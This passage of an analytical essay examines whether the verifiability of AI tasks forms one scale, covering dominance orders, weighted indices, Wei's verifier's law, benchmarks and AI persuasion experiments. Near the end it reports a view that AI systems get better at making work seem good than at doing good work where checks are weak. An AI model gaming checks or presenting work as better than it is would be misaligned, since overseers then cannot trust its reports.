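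How much a consensus proves depends on whether the judges' errors are independent. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and 11 judges, each right 70% of the time, all say yes. If they err independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹¹, or about 11,000 to 1. If all 11 rely on the same argument, and that argument is right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as for a single judge. The judges agree unanimously in both cases, so a tester who measures only agreement can't tell them apart.

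Physicists corrected their error because they could also test their beliefs by experiment. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for the effect that the Earth's motion through the aether should have had on light, and didn't find it. In 1905 Einstein's theory of special relativity removed the need for an aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has generally progressed in this way despite poor individual judgement, and that this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. The quality of expert judgement in a field therefore depends partly on how good its other checks are.

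The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, distinguishes what he calls internal properties, where the truth consists in human judgement, from external properties, where the truth is in the world. The distinction explains why agreement settles some questions and not others. Whether a joke is funny is an internal property, so if everyone in a theatre laughs, nobody can discover later that the joke wasn't funny to them. Whether a medical treatment works is an external property, and a treatment that every doctor in a hospital approves of may still do nothing for the patients.

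Low agreement also means different things in the two cases. If half the doctors think a treatment works and half think it doesn't, at least half of them are wrong. If only half the audience laughs at a joke, nobody has made a mistake, because the joke is funny to some people and not to others. A tester can then ask a narrower question, such as whether most people in this theatre laughed, and answer it by counting.

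Cunningham also lists things that take little effort to verify, and the list does not follow the usual ranking. It includes the soundness of a formalised proof, whether a joke is funny and whether an image looks good. His list of things that take a lot of effort to verify includes the soundness of a human-written proof and whether code fulfils its specification. Mathematics and software appear on both lists, and matters of taste, which people normally put near the bottom of the scale, are on the low-effort list.

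Cunningham treats internal properties as easy to verify and external ones as hard. This is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions in both directions. Last month's average gasoline price is an external fact that anyone can look up. Whether readers will still admire a new novel in a hundred years is a matter of human judgement, but nobody can check it today.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

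Bail decisions have the same problem as a forecast that leads a company to cancel a project. A judge has to predict whether a defendant released before trial will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. If the judge orders detention, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done.

Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of the 600 reoffend or miss their court date. Nobody can observe what the other 400 would have done if released, so if the judge had released everyone, the number of failures could have been anywhere from 90 to 490. The range stays this wide even if every colleague agrees with all 400 detentions. Comparing strict judges with lenient ones who hear similar cases can narrow it for large groups of defendants, but can't show whether a particular detention was necessary.

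Consistency checks can still catch some errors here, as they did in chess and forecasting. Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on legal decisions, using the principle that a longer criminal record should never improve a defendant's chance of bail, all else being equal. In one case, an AI judge granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record, so at least one of the two decisions must be wrong.

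As before, passing is weak evidence. A judge who overestimates the danger from every young defendant by the same amount would satisfy the principle. Most colleagues might share the prejudice and agree with the judge, so neither consistency nor agreement would expose the error.

### Whether a mis-stated theorem counts against verifiability

A defender of the single scale can reply that Lean worked correctly on problem 124, because the proof Alexeev submitted did prove the statement. If a builder exactly follows a wrong drawing, the fault lies with the drawing, not with the inspector who checked the building against it. On this view, fidelity is a property of specifications, and verifiability should mean only how well a check can test a stated criterion.

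That definition is reasonable. It separates two different faults and keeps formal proof at the top of the scale. But it gives odd results at the bottom. The criterion for a business plan could be "two of these three investors approve", which anyone can verify by asking them. The criterion for an essay could be a length of at least 2,000 words, which a computer can check as reliably as Lean checks a proof. Any domain can get a high grade if someone picks a convenient criterion, so the grade can't be used to rank domains.

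Verifiability can instead mean how well people can tell whether the work does what they want. Fidelity then counts, which reduces formal proof's lead. The lead shrinks only slightly when the theorem takes one line to state and many mathematicians have read that line before anyone proves it. It shrinks more when the statement is a long server specification that depends on assumptions about the network. In both cases, experts must judge whether the formal statement is the right one. Lean leaves them much less to judge, because they can study a page of definitions instead of a hundred pages of argument.

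Much of the apparent distance between the two ends comes from using the narrow meaning of verifiability at the top and the broad one at the bottom. People judge Lean by whether a proof establishes its stated theorem, but the investors by whether the business will succeed. Under the broad meaning, a proof of a well-understood theorem is still far easier to verify than a business plan, because reading a statement correctly is much easier than predicting a market. But not every formal proof has this advantage over every fuzzy judgement. People can recognise a bus in a picture without a specification, while the users of a verified server depend on someone having written the right one.

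## When several scales give one ordering

In some pairs of checks, one is better on every dimension, and in others neither is. In mathematics, a *total order* ranks every item in a collection against every other, as height does when no two people are equally tall. A *partial order* ranks some pairs and leaves the rest unranked. In both, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

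Comparing things on several dimensions usually gives a partial order. One flat *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on one, for instance if it is larger for the same rent. If one flat is larger and the other is cheaper, they are *incomparable*, but not necessarily equally good. A family may prefer the larger flat and a student the cheaper one, because they disagree about how much rent an extra room is worth.

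Scoring tasks with a single number puts them all in one order, apart from ties. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, follows Karpathy in representing verifiability as a number from 0 to 1. This is convenient in an equation, but it assumes that any two tasks can be compared by verifiability.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who rank domains by verifiability may mean that every dimension puts the domains in the same order, so any dimension will do. A single clear reversal refutes this. For example, forecasting ranks above software on soundness but below it on speed, because a forecaster's long record is a sounder check than a typical test suite but takes years longer to produce.

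They may instead mean that the dimensions differ but tend to go together, as height and weight do. One reversal can't refute this, just as one short, heavy person doesn't show that height and weight are unrelated. To refute it, someone would have to rate a broad sample of tasks and find little or no correlation between the dimensions.

People who say the dimensions put domains in one order may mean that they have chosen a weight for each dimension and ranked domains by the weighted total. Any set of weights gives a ranking, so nothing could refute this. It becomes testable only if they also claim that the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights, or that it predicts something, such as where AI improves fastest.

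### Five checks compared

The table rates five checks from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). The ratings are illustrative, not measured. Speed is high when delay is short.

| Check | Soundness | Speed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker on a given statement | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A chess player's results | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A forecaster's long record | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unit tests | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Expert panel on a policy essay | 0 | 1 | 2 |

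Dominance orders only three of the ten pairs. Chess results dominate the forecaster's record because they are faster and equal on the other two dimensions. Chess results and unit tests both dominate the expert panel. The proof checker is incomparable with the other four, because each of them has higher fidelity but is slower or less sound.

Five checks have 120 possible rankings. Without the proof checker, five rankings of the other four are consistent with the three dominance relations. The proof checker can take any of the five positions, from first to last, in each of these, so 25 rankings remain and dominance rules out the other 95.

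That freedom depends on a single rating, the proof checker's 1 for fidelity. A 3 might be fairer for a theorem that is easy to state correctly. The proof checker would then dominate the other four, and only five rankings would remain.

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose ratings on different dimensions are unrelated and there are no ties. For any two checks, the one that is ahead on one dimension then has a 1/2 chance of being ahead on each of the others. With three dimensions, one check dominates the other in 1/4 of pairs. Adding completeness, cost, granularity, agreement and safety of checking brings the number of dimensions to eight and lowers the share to 1/128. Positive correlation between the dimensions raises these shares, so the number of pairs with a clear order depends largely on the strength of that correlation.

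### What the weights decide

A weighted total ranks the pairs that dominance does not. The table gives the totals for four sets of weights, each listed in the order soundness, speed, fidelity. The bottom row gives each check's lowest rating.

| Rule | Proof | Chess | Forecasts | Tests | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
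| Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tests score 2.4 and forecasts 1.2 when speed gets most of the weight, but forecasts score 2.4 and tests 1.6 when soundness does. Tests score 3 points higher than forecasts on speed, 2 lower on soundness and 1 lower on fidelity, so their weighted score is higher whenever three times the speed weight exceeds twice the soundness weight plus the fidelity weight. If soundness and fidelity have equal weights, tests score higher when speed gets more than a third of the total weight.

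The proof checker ranks first when speed gets most of the weight and last when fidelity gets 80% of it. If soundness and speed are weighted equally, the checker ranks last once fidelity gets more than about 71%. Few people would give fidelity that much weight for checking mathematics, but someone commissioning a safety-critical server might, if they worried mainly about whether the specification was right.

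Leaving ties aside, varying the weights produces only 16 of the 25 rankings that dominance allows. For example, no set of weights puts the experts above the forecasts and the proof checker last. The experts rank above the forecasts only if speed has a heavy weight, and then the proof checker ranks above the experts.

Economists face the same problem with the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into one score. If a country gets healthier but its schools get worse, whether it has improved overall depends on the weights. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) shows that some country rankings stay the same whatever the weights, while others depend on them. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2016) tested countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013 against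 a selected set of alternative weights, and found that more than two thirds were not robust.

### Scoring a check by its weakest rating

A weighted total lets a strength make up for a weakness, even when in practice it can't. A forecast that nobody can check until 2040 can't help you decide whom to hire next month, however sound the eventual verdict. The weakest-link rule therefore scores each check by its lowest rating. In the example, chess comes first with 2, proof and tests tie at 1, and forecasts and experts tie at 0.

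Ranking checks by their lowest rating never reverses a dominance relation, because a check that is at least as good as another on every dimension can't have a lower minimum. But only the lowest rating counts, so the forecaster's record, which is excellent on two dimensions, ties with an expert panel that is excellent on none.

Some indices mix the two rules. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, scored how feasible it is to train AI on US work tasks by reinforcement learning. A task that requires a human body gets zero. Every other task gets the plain average of eight ratings from 1 to 10, rescaled to 0 to 100. They defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no more trainable than one with the opposite problem.

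That argument supports a weakest-link rule at least as well as an average. The paper calls a simulable environment a prerequisite, yet a task rated 1 for simulability and 10 on everything else would score 87.5, higher than the average of 76 for data entry keyers, the highest-scoring occupation. Few real tasks have such lopsided ratings, so the problem may seldom affect the index.

### Why adding ratings needs a common unit

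The ratings in the example are ordinal, so a 3 for speed is better than a 2, but the ratings don't show how much better. Adding the ratings treats every step as the same size, both within a dimension and across dimensions.

With equal weights, forecasts and tests tie, because both sets of ratings add up to 6. Relabeling the top level of speed as 4 raises the total for tests to 7 and puts them ahead of forecasts. Relabeling the top level of soundness instead puts forecasts ahead by 7 to 6. Neither relabeling changes the checks themselves or the order of the levels. Dominance doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order within each dimension.

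The sums are meaningful only if someone decides how much of one dimension is worth giving up for another. Weights of 0.2 for soundness and 0.6 for speed imply that one step of speed is worth three steps of soundness. A developer testing the colour of a button might accept that trade, but a company testing a pacemaker shouldn't. Money could be the common unit if users could state what they would pay for each step, but their prices would differ.

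The weakest-link rule doesn't assume equal steps, but it still assumes that a 1 for soundness is as bad as a 1 for fidelity.

### How many rankings the partial order needs

A partial order can also be described by a set of total orders, or rankings. The *order dimension* is the smallest number of rankings needed to reproduce the partial order exactly. An item that dominates another must rank above it in every ranking, and the order of any incomparable pair must differ between at least two rankings.

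For the five checks, the order dimension is two. These rankings do the job:

- proof, chess, forecasts, tests, experts
- tests, chess, experts, forecasts, proof

Both rankings put chess above forecasts and experts, and tests above experts. They order the other seven pairs differently. For instance, the proof checker comes first in one and last in the other. A single ranking would order all ten pairs, so two are needed, but a third isn't, even though the table has three columns.

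This doesn't mean that two underlying qualities explain the ratings. The rankings needn't correspond to anything measurable, and no weights would produce the ranking that puts proof last. The small number of checks also limits the result. By a theorem of order theory, four or more items never need more rankings than half their number, so five checks never need more than two.

Comparing just six checks can require three rankings. Suppose three checks are each useless on a different one of three dimensions and excellent on the other two, while another three are each weak on a different dimension and useless on the other two. No two rankings can capture which of these checks match or beat which others on all three dimensions.

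### How to measure the dimensions

Invented ratings can't show whether the dimensions correlate in general. In the example, speed and fidelity give opposite orders for six of the seven pairs with no tie on either dimension, but a set of five contrasting checks is bound to exaggerate conflict. Measuring the correlation would require many tasks, sampled without regard to their ratings, and a specific check for each.

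Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did something similar for the abilities that tasks require. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. Describing the levels this way makes their meaning independent of the other tasks in the sample.

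Five people rated a sample of questions. Their agreement on the 18 scales averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. They then settled on one set of ratings through the Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching consensus. GPT-4o's ratings matched the consensus well enough that Zhou and colleagues had it rate all 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

They then calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely two scales agree on the order of the questions. Most were low or moderate, and only two exceeded 0.8. They note that even a correlation of 0.8 allows some questions to score 0 on one scale and high on the other. If two sets of ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution and correlate at 0.8, they put about a fifth of all pairs of questions in opposite orders.

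Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two scales put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the two shares add up to 1, so dominance on those two scales orders (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs. A tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs have a clear order and the order of the other 20% depends on the weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, link tau in this way to the share of comparisons that keep their order when the weights change.

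Factor analysis could show whether one hidden quantity explains most of the correlations. If so, a single score would lose little information. But the result depends on the sample. Zhou and colleagues warn that factors extracted from the scores of AI systems changed within months as new systems appeared, and that their own correlations depend on their choice of benchmarks. A sample with many arithmetic exercises and many policy essays would make the dimensions of verifiability look closely related, because the exercises score high on most of them and the essays score low.

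Raters can create correlations too. In a halo effect, a good impression of one quality raises the ratings for others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related fault in language models, whose verdict on one criterion depends on which others they assess with it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its language-model judges assess one criterion at a time in the main experiment. Raters of verifiability could do the same, or different people could rate each dimension.

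However, a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes most of the raw correlation between qualities of an essay to real differences in ability, since good writers tend to do several things well. Its estimates of the remaining halo effect for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Preventing halo effects is therefore better than trying to subtract them afterwards.

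A researcher can measure some dimensions without relying on opinions. They can time the delay, add up the cost and estimate soundness by submitting outputs with known faults. Fidelity is harder to measure because someone has to decide what people want from the work.

### What existing data show

No public dataset appears to rate a broad range of tasks separately on soundness, delay and fidelity. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink come closest. They excluded physical work and used the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate 10,045 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They rated the tasks on eight dimensions, including how people can verify the result, how dense the feedback is and whether the task leaves a tangible output. In a principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, one component explained 69.0% of the variation. A second explained 13.2% and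 mostly reflected whether software can do the task without a graphical interface.

This is good evidence that many properties relevant to training are correlated. It is weaker evidence about the dimensions of verifiability, because the verification rating uses the usual single scale, from a deterministic program to contested professional judgement, which can't show conflicts between soundness and fidelity. The feedback rating combines delay with granularity, so it can't show conflicts between those two either.

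The model also rated all eight dimensions in one request, which makes halo effects more likely. Two other models gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.90 for individual tasks, but they used the same prompt and could have the same bias.

The project also shows how much a correlation can depend on the sample. Across all occupations, the index correlates at 0.912 with an established measure of how much language models can speed up work. Without the physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.379. Jobs such as dishwashing score near the bottom on both measures, which accounts for much of the apparent agreement.

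Two measures of how well models verify answers can also rank the same tasks differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models judged answers more accurately on tasks that models solved more often. But when a model checked its own answers, the expected improvement from discarding those it judged wrong was essentially uncorrelated with how often models solved the task.

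A dataset on creative work comes closer to measuring fidelity. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 tasks in seven domains, such as predicting which jokes readers upvote or which papers win prizes. It compares three sources of predictions for each task: programs, programs combined with written criteria that a language model applies, and a model trained directly on the texts and people's choices. How close the programs come to the trained model indicates how much of people's preference an automatic check can capture.

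On tasks where written criteria captured less of the preference, programs tended to capture less too, with a correlation of 0.63. Humour was the exception. On one joke forum, written criteria captured about 85% of what the trained model could predict about upvotes, but across the humour tasks, programs captured only 34% of what the written criteria did, the lowest share of any domain. This fits the claim that the dimensions differ but correlate, though the study measures preference rather than correctness and doesn't cover soundness or delay.

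It also found large differences within domains. In creative writing, written criteria captured everything the trained model could predict about which stories editors chose for best-of lists, but only 57% of what the model could predict about readers' votes.

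## Whether one scale predicts where AI improves

Many people who rank domains by verifiability mainly want to predict the order in which AI will master them, from most verifiable to least. A single score could be useful for this even if it doesn't show how a domain does on each dimension, just as a pupil's average grade may predict whether they will finish university without showing whether they are better at chemistry or French.

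### The argument for one scale

According to Wei's verifier's law, the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Karpathy likewise treats verifiability as the most predictive feature of a task.

Training alternates between attempts and verdicts, so quicker verdicts allow more rounds in the same time. If a model needs 1,000 rounds in sequence, the waiting adds up to less than three hours when each verdict takes ten seconds, 2.7 years when it takes a day, and 1,000 years when it takes a year. Grading more attempts at once gives the model more to learn from in each round but doesn't shorten the wait. Wei believes this speed of iteration is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

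The properties that help training tend to occur together, so nobody has to weigh speed against consistency. A program that can grade a task can usually do so within seconds, in thousands of parallel copies, and with the same verdict every time.

People can build a check where none exists. Someone who writes an answer key once can use it to grade millions of attempts. On this view, a domain near the bottom of the scale is one where nobody has built a check yet, and its position shows how much work remains.

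Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check any proposed arrangement and rank it against the others. People want just one good answer to one unsolved problem, so the system doesn't have to do well on problems it hasn't practised on, as a model normally would. Wei predicted in July 2025 that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five of his properties within the next few years, and it is too early to say whether he was right.

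The law is about how easy a task is to check in absolute terms, which is what helps training and what Wei's five properties describe. This is easy to confuse with asymmetry, the gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking it. A sudoku has a large gap, while adding two 900-digit numbers has almost none, because checking the sum takes about as much work as finding it. Computers have long been able to add such numbers despite the small gap.

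Even if the law is true, it doesn't establish an order of domains. It predicts that AI will solve the easily verified tasks, but AI might also master some others early for a different reason. The law is also hard to refute with counterexamples, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and its defenders can say that any task AI hasn't solved is not yet possible. Ranking domains requires the stronger claim that AI generally solves harder-to-verify tasks later.

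### When a good check has nothing to grade

There is good evidence that easy checks help AI improve. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) reports tremendous progress in coding, mathematics and web search, where an AI agent can check its work and try again until the result is satisfactory. However, these fields also have plenty of material to learn from, and companies will pay well for the work, so verifiability may not be the only cause.

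A check also helps training only if some attempts are better than others. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the eight will succeed 57% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 0.8%, so on almost every problem all eight attempts fail and the model has no better attempt to learn from. The same check is therefore useful for training one model and nearly useless for training a weaker one.

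One experiment illustrates this with 12 models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. The researcher asked each model three times to reproduce a 2018 study of debate between AI systems. In that study, a small neural network had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Two players took turns revealing these pixels, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one. They chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores many possible sequences of moves. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

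GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-4 got both the judge and the game wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a real search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but had subtle faults, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three of GPT-5.6's.

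The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 would have failed a pass-or-fail check, so the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly. The researcher concludes that a task can look unverifiable simply because the attempts are too poor for any check to tell them apart.

That is a fair warning against judging a task by the failures of early models. But the experiment is weaker evidence about open-ended research, because the task was to copy published work, and someone who understood that work could list what a correct copy needed. Nobody can write such a list for a research idea whose value is still unknown. The 14 requirements also aren't equally difficult, so meeting seven of them doesn't mean the work is half done.

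The length of a task can matter as much as how reliably its result can be checked. A one-hour coding job and a six-month software project may both end with a reliable test suite, which would put them at the same place on the scale. But a model can practise the short job thousands of times and the long project far less often. The long project also has the same credit-assignment problem as a chess game, because it is hard to tell from the final result which steps helped.

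### Tasks that benchmarks leave out

Wei supports the law by noting that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He says almost all popular benchmarks from the past ten years have his first four properties: people agree on what is good, and answers can be checked quickly, in bulk and with little noise. He adds that benchmarks without these properties would be unlikely to become popular.

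That last remark undermines the evidence that the four properties go together. Suppose each of 1,600 tasks has an even chance of having each property, independently of the others. About 100 tasks will have all four. If only those become popular benchmarks, someone who studies benchmarks will always find the properties together, even though they are unrelated among tasks in general.

The same selection weakens the claim that AI improves fastest where its work is easy to check. A long list of solved benchmarks shows that AI can master easily verified tasks, but not that it masters them sooner than other tasks. Testing that would require measuring progress on hard-to-verify tasks too, which is difficult because it is hard to tell whether AI has done them correctly.

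The properties may still be related despite the selection effect. A program that grades in seconds can also run in many copies, so speed and bulk have a common cause. The strong correlations in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index are better evidence for a common scale because they come from ordinary work tasks rather than benchmarks, though halo effects may have inflated them.

But whatever makes checks both fast and easy to run in bulk doesn't also give them the other properties. A fast check may not measure success accurately, and people can agree on what counts as success without having a fast way to check it. One of Wei's examples is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test on a general population, even if people agreed in advance to count fewer heart attacks as success.

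*benchmarking real work* argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks. On its definition, a task can be fuzzy because the goal is unclear, or because it is hard to check whether someone has achieved a clear goal. The essay suggests that long software jobs contain more of this work than the benchmarks do, and therefore puts less weight on trends in time horizons.

This omission matters if a fuzzy two-hour task is harder for AI than a clean one. *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that it plausibly is, and that benchmarks full of clean tasks therefore overstate what AI can do in real work. Suppose a model completes 80% of clean two-hour tasks and 40% of fuzzy ones. If half of real work is fuzzy, the model completes 60% of it, but scores 76% on a benchmark in which 90% of the tasks are clean.

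The criticism gives some support to the single scale, because it depends on AI doing worse on fuzzy tasks, which is probably true at present. But benchmarks with few fuzzy tasks can't show how large the gap in performance is, or whether it is growing.

### What money can buy

People can build a missing check in advance, but the effort required depends on which property is missing. Preparation sometimes removes most of the work of checking and sometimes only some of it. Wei points out that a list of famous Dutch footballers would make it easier to grade answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a grader would still have to look up obscure players.

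*90 of human expertise is not verifiable*, an article from a company that collects training tasks, reports that one expert may spend 30 to 40 hours on a single task, including inventing the scenario, designing the check and trying the task on models. The whole process can take four weeks. In one data-science project, about 70% of the tasks needed changes to reach the right difficulty, which often meant that a model succeeded in one to seven of ten attempts. The company has an interest in making this work look hard, but the difficulty requirement makes sense because a model learns little from a task it always fails or always completes.

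At 35 hours each, 1,000 such tasks would take one person 35,000 hours, or about 19 years of work. But a developer with enough money could hire 1,000 experts and have the tasks in about a month, so engineering works well for a check whose main weakness is cost.

Running a thousand diet trials side by side gives much more information than running one, but it doesn't shorten the delay, because each trial still takes years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* similarly argues that clinical trials would take years even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds. Diet researchers could get results sooner by measuring weight after a month instead of heart disease after a decade, but this reduces fidelity, because people often lose weight on a diet and then regain it.

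A rubric, or list of marking criteria, can increase agreement in a similar way. If examiners award marks for a clear thesis, three pieces of evidence and a conclusion, they will probably agree more often about an essay's grade, but they may give full marks to a poor essay that meets those criteria.

Another approach is to grade fuzzy work by its effects. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a document about company culture. Nobody can easily say whether the document is good, but an employer could measure whether profits rise. The note suggests grading AI research ideas the same way, since good ones eventually lead to better benchmark scores.

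Measurements of effects like these can be very noisy. Suppose a good culture document raises annual profits by 1%, while profits at similar companies vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 10%. A tester compares *n* companies that use the document with *n* that don't. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10% × √(2/*n*), so the 1% gain equals two standard errors when *n* is 800. Judging one document therefore takes 1,600 companies and a year. More money can add companies to the test, but it can't make the year of profits arrive sooner.

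Some critics therefore deny that hard-to-verify tasks form a natural kind. They compare these tasks to "non-ravens", a category of birds that have little in common beyond not being ravens. One supporter of this view expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

This forecast is more specific than the single scale's, and the examples support it. Refereeing a long proof and testing a diet are both hard, and a single score might rate them equally. But a developer can pay more referees or translate the proof into Lean, while the diet's long-term effects will take as long as before to appear. If both tasks are valuable, AI should improve at long proofs first.

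A task's other features can also outweigh its verifiability. In the model in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, ν is the share of decisions on which the AI can't predict what the person wants, and *v* is verifiability from 0 to 1. One of its simulations sets the human effort per decision at

ν(1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05(1 − *v*) + 0.02.

This comes to 0.18 for a very novel task with a perfect check (ν = 0.8, *v* = 1) and 0.17 for a routine task with no automatic check (ν = 0.1, *v* = 0). The numbers are illustrative, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. But the example shows how a task with a perfect check can need about as much human help as one with none, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't help people decide what to ask for.

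### Mathematics and persuasion

The strongest evidence that a single scale predicts where AI improves comes from mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The improvement is very large, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in between.

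Yet GPT-6 Astra, which achieved the 97.6%, solved only 3% of the open Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it. A computer can check a formal proof of an open problem as reliably as the answer to a benchmark question, but the open problems are harder to solve. This doesn't refute the verifier's law, which allows for tasks that AI can't yet solve, but nobody could have predicted the gap from verifiability alone.

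Persuasion is a harder case for the scale, because most people would put it near the bottom. No program can determine whether an argument about immigration policy is good, and reasonable people disagree. But in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

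In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved the average rating, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
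|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it.

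In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

The researchers measured how much a numerical rating changed straight after a short conversation. This check gives a result within minutes that everyone can agree on, and it works on thousands of conversations at once. Individual ratings are noisy, but averages over a thousand conversations are much less so. By Wei's criteria, persuasion measured this way is quite verifiable.

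Persuasion is weakest on fidelity, at least if the goal is to leave people better informed. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

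AI's results were also less impressive on a slower check. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI still led by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

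A defender of the single scale could reply that persuasion was always verifiable and people were wrong to rank it near the bottom. The reply has some merit, because companies have long tested which advertisements sell more. But if people move a domain up the scale after AI succeeds at it, no result can count against the scale, so it can't predict where AI will improve.

The reply also gets the likely cause wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used existing commercial models and prompted them to provide information, which earlier research had found effective. The companies may have trained the models to win people's approval, which could help with persuasion, but much of the advantage seems to have come from how much the models wrote and how fast. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI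 to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. AI can therefore overtake people in a domain because it writes faster, even if the domain has no check that is good for training.

Forecasting is also hard to fit on a single scale. Forecasts take months to check, yet the best AI systems roughly match the best people on short-term questions. Backtesting avoids some of the delay, but a ranking based on how long people wait for an outcome would have placed forecasting well below where AI's progress puts it.

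Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. This is a judgement from experience rather than a measurement. If it is right, people will overestimate progress most in domains near the bottom of the scale, and a correct forecast of slow improvement there could look wrong.

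In a fair test of the single scale, researchers would fix the ranking before anyone knew the results. They could sample tasks from ordinary work, rate the checks available for each task on every dimension, measure how well current models do the tasks, and measure again two years later. If a total score predicted the improvement as well as the separate ratings did, forecasters could safely use one scale. Experts would have to grade the fuzzy tasks, at considerable expense, because a sample limited to tasks that a program can grade would have the same selection problem as the benchmarks.

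## Whether one scale misleads safety planning

A wrong forecast of where AI will improve may do little harm. Safety planners use verifiability for a riskier purpose, which is deciding how far to rely on work that AI has done. The argument that a single scale misleads them has three premises:

1. Safety planners use verifiability to decide where they can trust AI's work and where to try out methods of overseeing it.
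2. Checks have different weaknesses, and these need different remedies.
3. A single score hides which weakness a check has.

If all three are true, planners who rely on one score will sometimes take evidence from the wrong tasks and apply the wrong remedies.

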